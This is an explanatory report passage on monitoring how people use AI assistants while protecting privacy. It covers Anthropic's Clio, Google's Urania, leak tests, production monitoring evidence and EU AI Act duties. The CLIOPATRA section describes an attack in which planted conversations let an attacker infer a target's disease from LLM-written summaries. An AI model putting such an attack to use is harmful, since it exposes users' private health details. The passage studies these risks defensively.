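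1. **Extraction.** A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, with instructions to leave out private details. Code adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. **Clustering.** Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the answers into groups around central points. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
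3. **Summary.** A model looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. **Privacy audit.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones. Analysts can browse them on a map and colour them by another attribute, such as the share of refusals.

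To test Clio, the researchers had a model write 19,476 conversations on known subjects. Clio assigned them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In real use, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though each conversation looked harmless by itself. Anthropic banned the accounts.

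Clio is less reliable at judging quality than at identifying subject matter. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures cover only topics, and that nobody had validated Clio's answers about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find some fault in every one, however small, unless it may answer "nothing notable". It also tends to exaggerate, and can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the free-form groups to understand what each category contains.

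Privacy makes such mistakes harder to find because nobody can check a description against the conversations it is based on. Outside researchers who used the system this year first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that the prompt was badly worded.

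For the support tool, a system like Clio could reveal a new group called "family members who disagree about a refund". The makers could then write test emails of that kind and measure how the tool handles them.

### Urania: a mathematical guarantee and its price

Clio protects privacy mainly by instructing models to leave out private details, and nobody can prove that a model will always follow the instructions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that instead offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can affect what the system publishes.

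Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

If ε (epsilon) is 0.1 and δ (delta) is zero, including your conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. A reader of the results can therefore learn very little about whether you took part or what you wrote. A larger ε gives weaker protection, and δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails.

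Urania achieves this by adding random noise at several points. It computes the centres of the groups with noise, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups that then look too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest resulting counts. A model then writes the description from those keywords alone, so nothing a user typed can reach the description directly.

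Noise hides rare subjects first. The researchers ran Urania on public chat data and measured how many of the topics in a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

| Privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

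The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one, and the researchers couldn't determine which topics had disappeared. This is a serious drawback for monitoring, because a new kind of failure usually starts out rare.

Even the high setting gives a fairly loose guarantee. Group sizes add 1 to Urania's ε, bringing the total to 4, not counting the noise budget for the keyword list. At that level, including or leaving out one conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 55 (e^4). The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person who has had fifty conversations.

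A model judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, perhaps because keywords force a summary to be concise. But when the judge scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

More data makes the trade-off easier, because the same noise matters less in a larger count. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania to study image conversations, with a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics, which allows a change of about 4%. They had 2.1 million conversations, while the support tool gets only 40,000 emails a month.

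### Can the summaries leak?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether summaries of many conversations can expose one person. One of them, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026), planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped and summarised them. When the summaries quoted users directly, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. None leaked after Mehta dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and used code to remove text that looked like personal details, though the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The code also searched for patterns resembling the planted strings, so the absence of leaks is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems. The code wouldn't catch an identifying description such as "the only vet in the village".

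*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio's design against an attacker who adds their own conversations to the data. It used a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats, not Anthropic's live system. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease from the published summaries. With Claude models running the copy, the best attack succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an educated guess. With Qwen models, it succeeded for 81%.

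A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when it found a match. With Claude models, every guess was right, but it made no guess for most targets. It exposed 2% of a set of 100,000 chats when the attacker knew five symptoms. The researchers left the privacy audit out of their main experiments. They tested it separately and report that it missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers contacted it, but considers such an attack impractical. It discloses a study's time period only afterwards, samples randomly from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review every description before release. Sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to create about 49,000, and the target's own chat would have only a one-in-a-thousand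 chance of being included.

Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, since it didn't include planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. The audit is evidence that ordinary readers can't identify people from these particular summaries, which is compatible with *CLIOPATRA*'s evidence that the design has no guarantee against a determined attacker. Kairouz also co-wrote Urania, so he has an interest in the case for formal guarantees, but that doesn't affect the measurements.

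### Who can use these tools?

It is mostly the platforms that can learn from users' conversations without reading them. Anthropic runs Clio on its own servers. The 2024 study and this year's pilot left out business and API customers, though Anthropic has covered API traffic in other reports. Even if such a report included the support tool's emails, the tool's makers would see only combined figures for many businesses, not results for their own tool.

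A prompt author who keeps full logs could build something similar, since the method needs only a model, an embedding program and a standard algorithm. At the price Tamkin and colleagues give, processing a month of the support tool's emails would cost about $20. The makers would need the shops' permission to process the text this way. A sensible minimum group size might also remove most of what they hoped to discover, because 30 emails about disagreeing couples could fall below it.

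The author of a custom GPT or an app that sends nothing back has no logs to summarise. An app could still report a single yes or no from each phone, such as whether a runtime check rejected the summary, with noise added before the answer leaves the device, a technique called local differential privacy. Suppose each phone gives the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. No single report reveals much, because a "yes" is only three times as likely from a phone with a rejected summary as from one without. But a rise in the rejection rate from 1% to 2% would raise the share of "yes" reports only from 25.5% to 26%, so the developer would need about 65,000 reports to detect it, compared with 1,200 without noise. That is feasible for an app with a million users but not for one with a thousand.

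### How well does monitoring work in practice?

There is little evidence on how well monitoring methods work in production. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in production, 37 of them academic and the rest from practitioners and vendors. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The gap is especially clear for generative AI, where most of the evidence comes from outside academic journals and includes vendors' own claims. No source in the review covers a whole production system from incoming data to business results.

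The review also found that tools automate the detection of problems much more than the steps before and after it. People still have to decide what to measure, investigate alarms and choose a response. Even if the support tool's makers bought a monitoring product, they would still have to work out why the urgency labels had changed.

Rao and colleagues report on NIST workshops that drew about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They write that practitioners lack trusted standards and often don't know which measurements to choose, what level should trigger an alarm or what to do when one goes off. Many have no reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Logs are scattered across systems, customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and more detailed monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. The report collects opinions and published work, so it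 doesn't establish how common each problem is.

Human behaviour made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the research papers, which, according to the report, may be a sign that researchers have neglected it. Practitioners wanted to know who was using a system, what those people intended and how using it changed them, none of which can be learned from error counts and response times.

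### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require monitoring of high-risk systems. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer, which uses the system, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider and the authorities about serious risks or incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. A provider that can't see the outputs may therefore depend on its deployers for the data.

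In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and set new dates. The deployers' duties and the rules that define high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. These dates don't cover the separate chapter on providers' duties to monitor and report incidents, but those duties concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

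Providers must base their monitoring on a written plan. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by September 2, 2027, three months before the first of these dates. The support tool almost certainly falls outside the high-risk rules, since summarising emails for shops is not a listed use. If its makers adapted it to rank job applications for employers, they would have to write such a plan.
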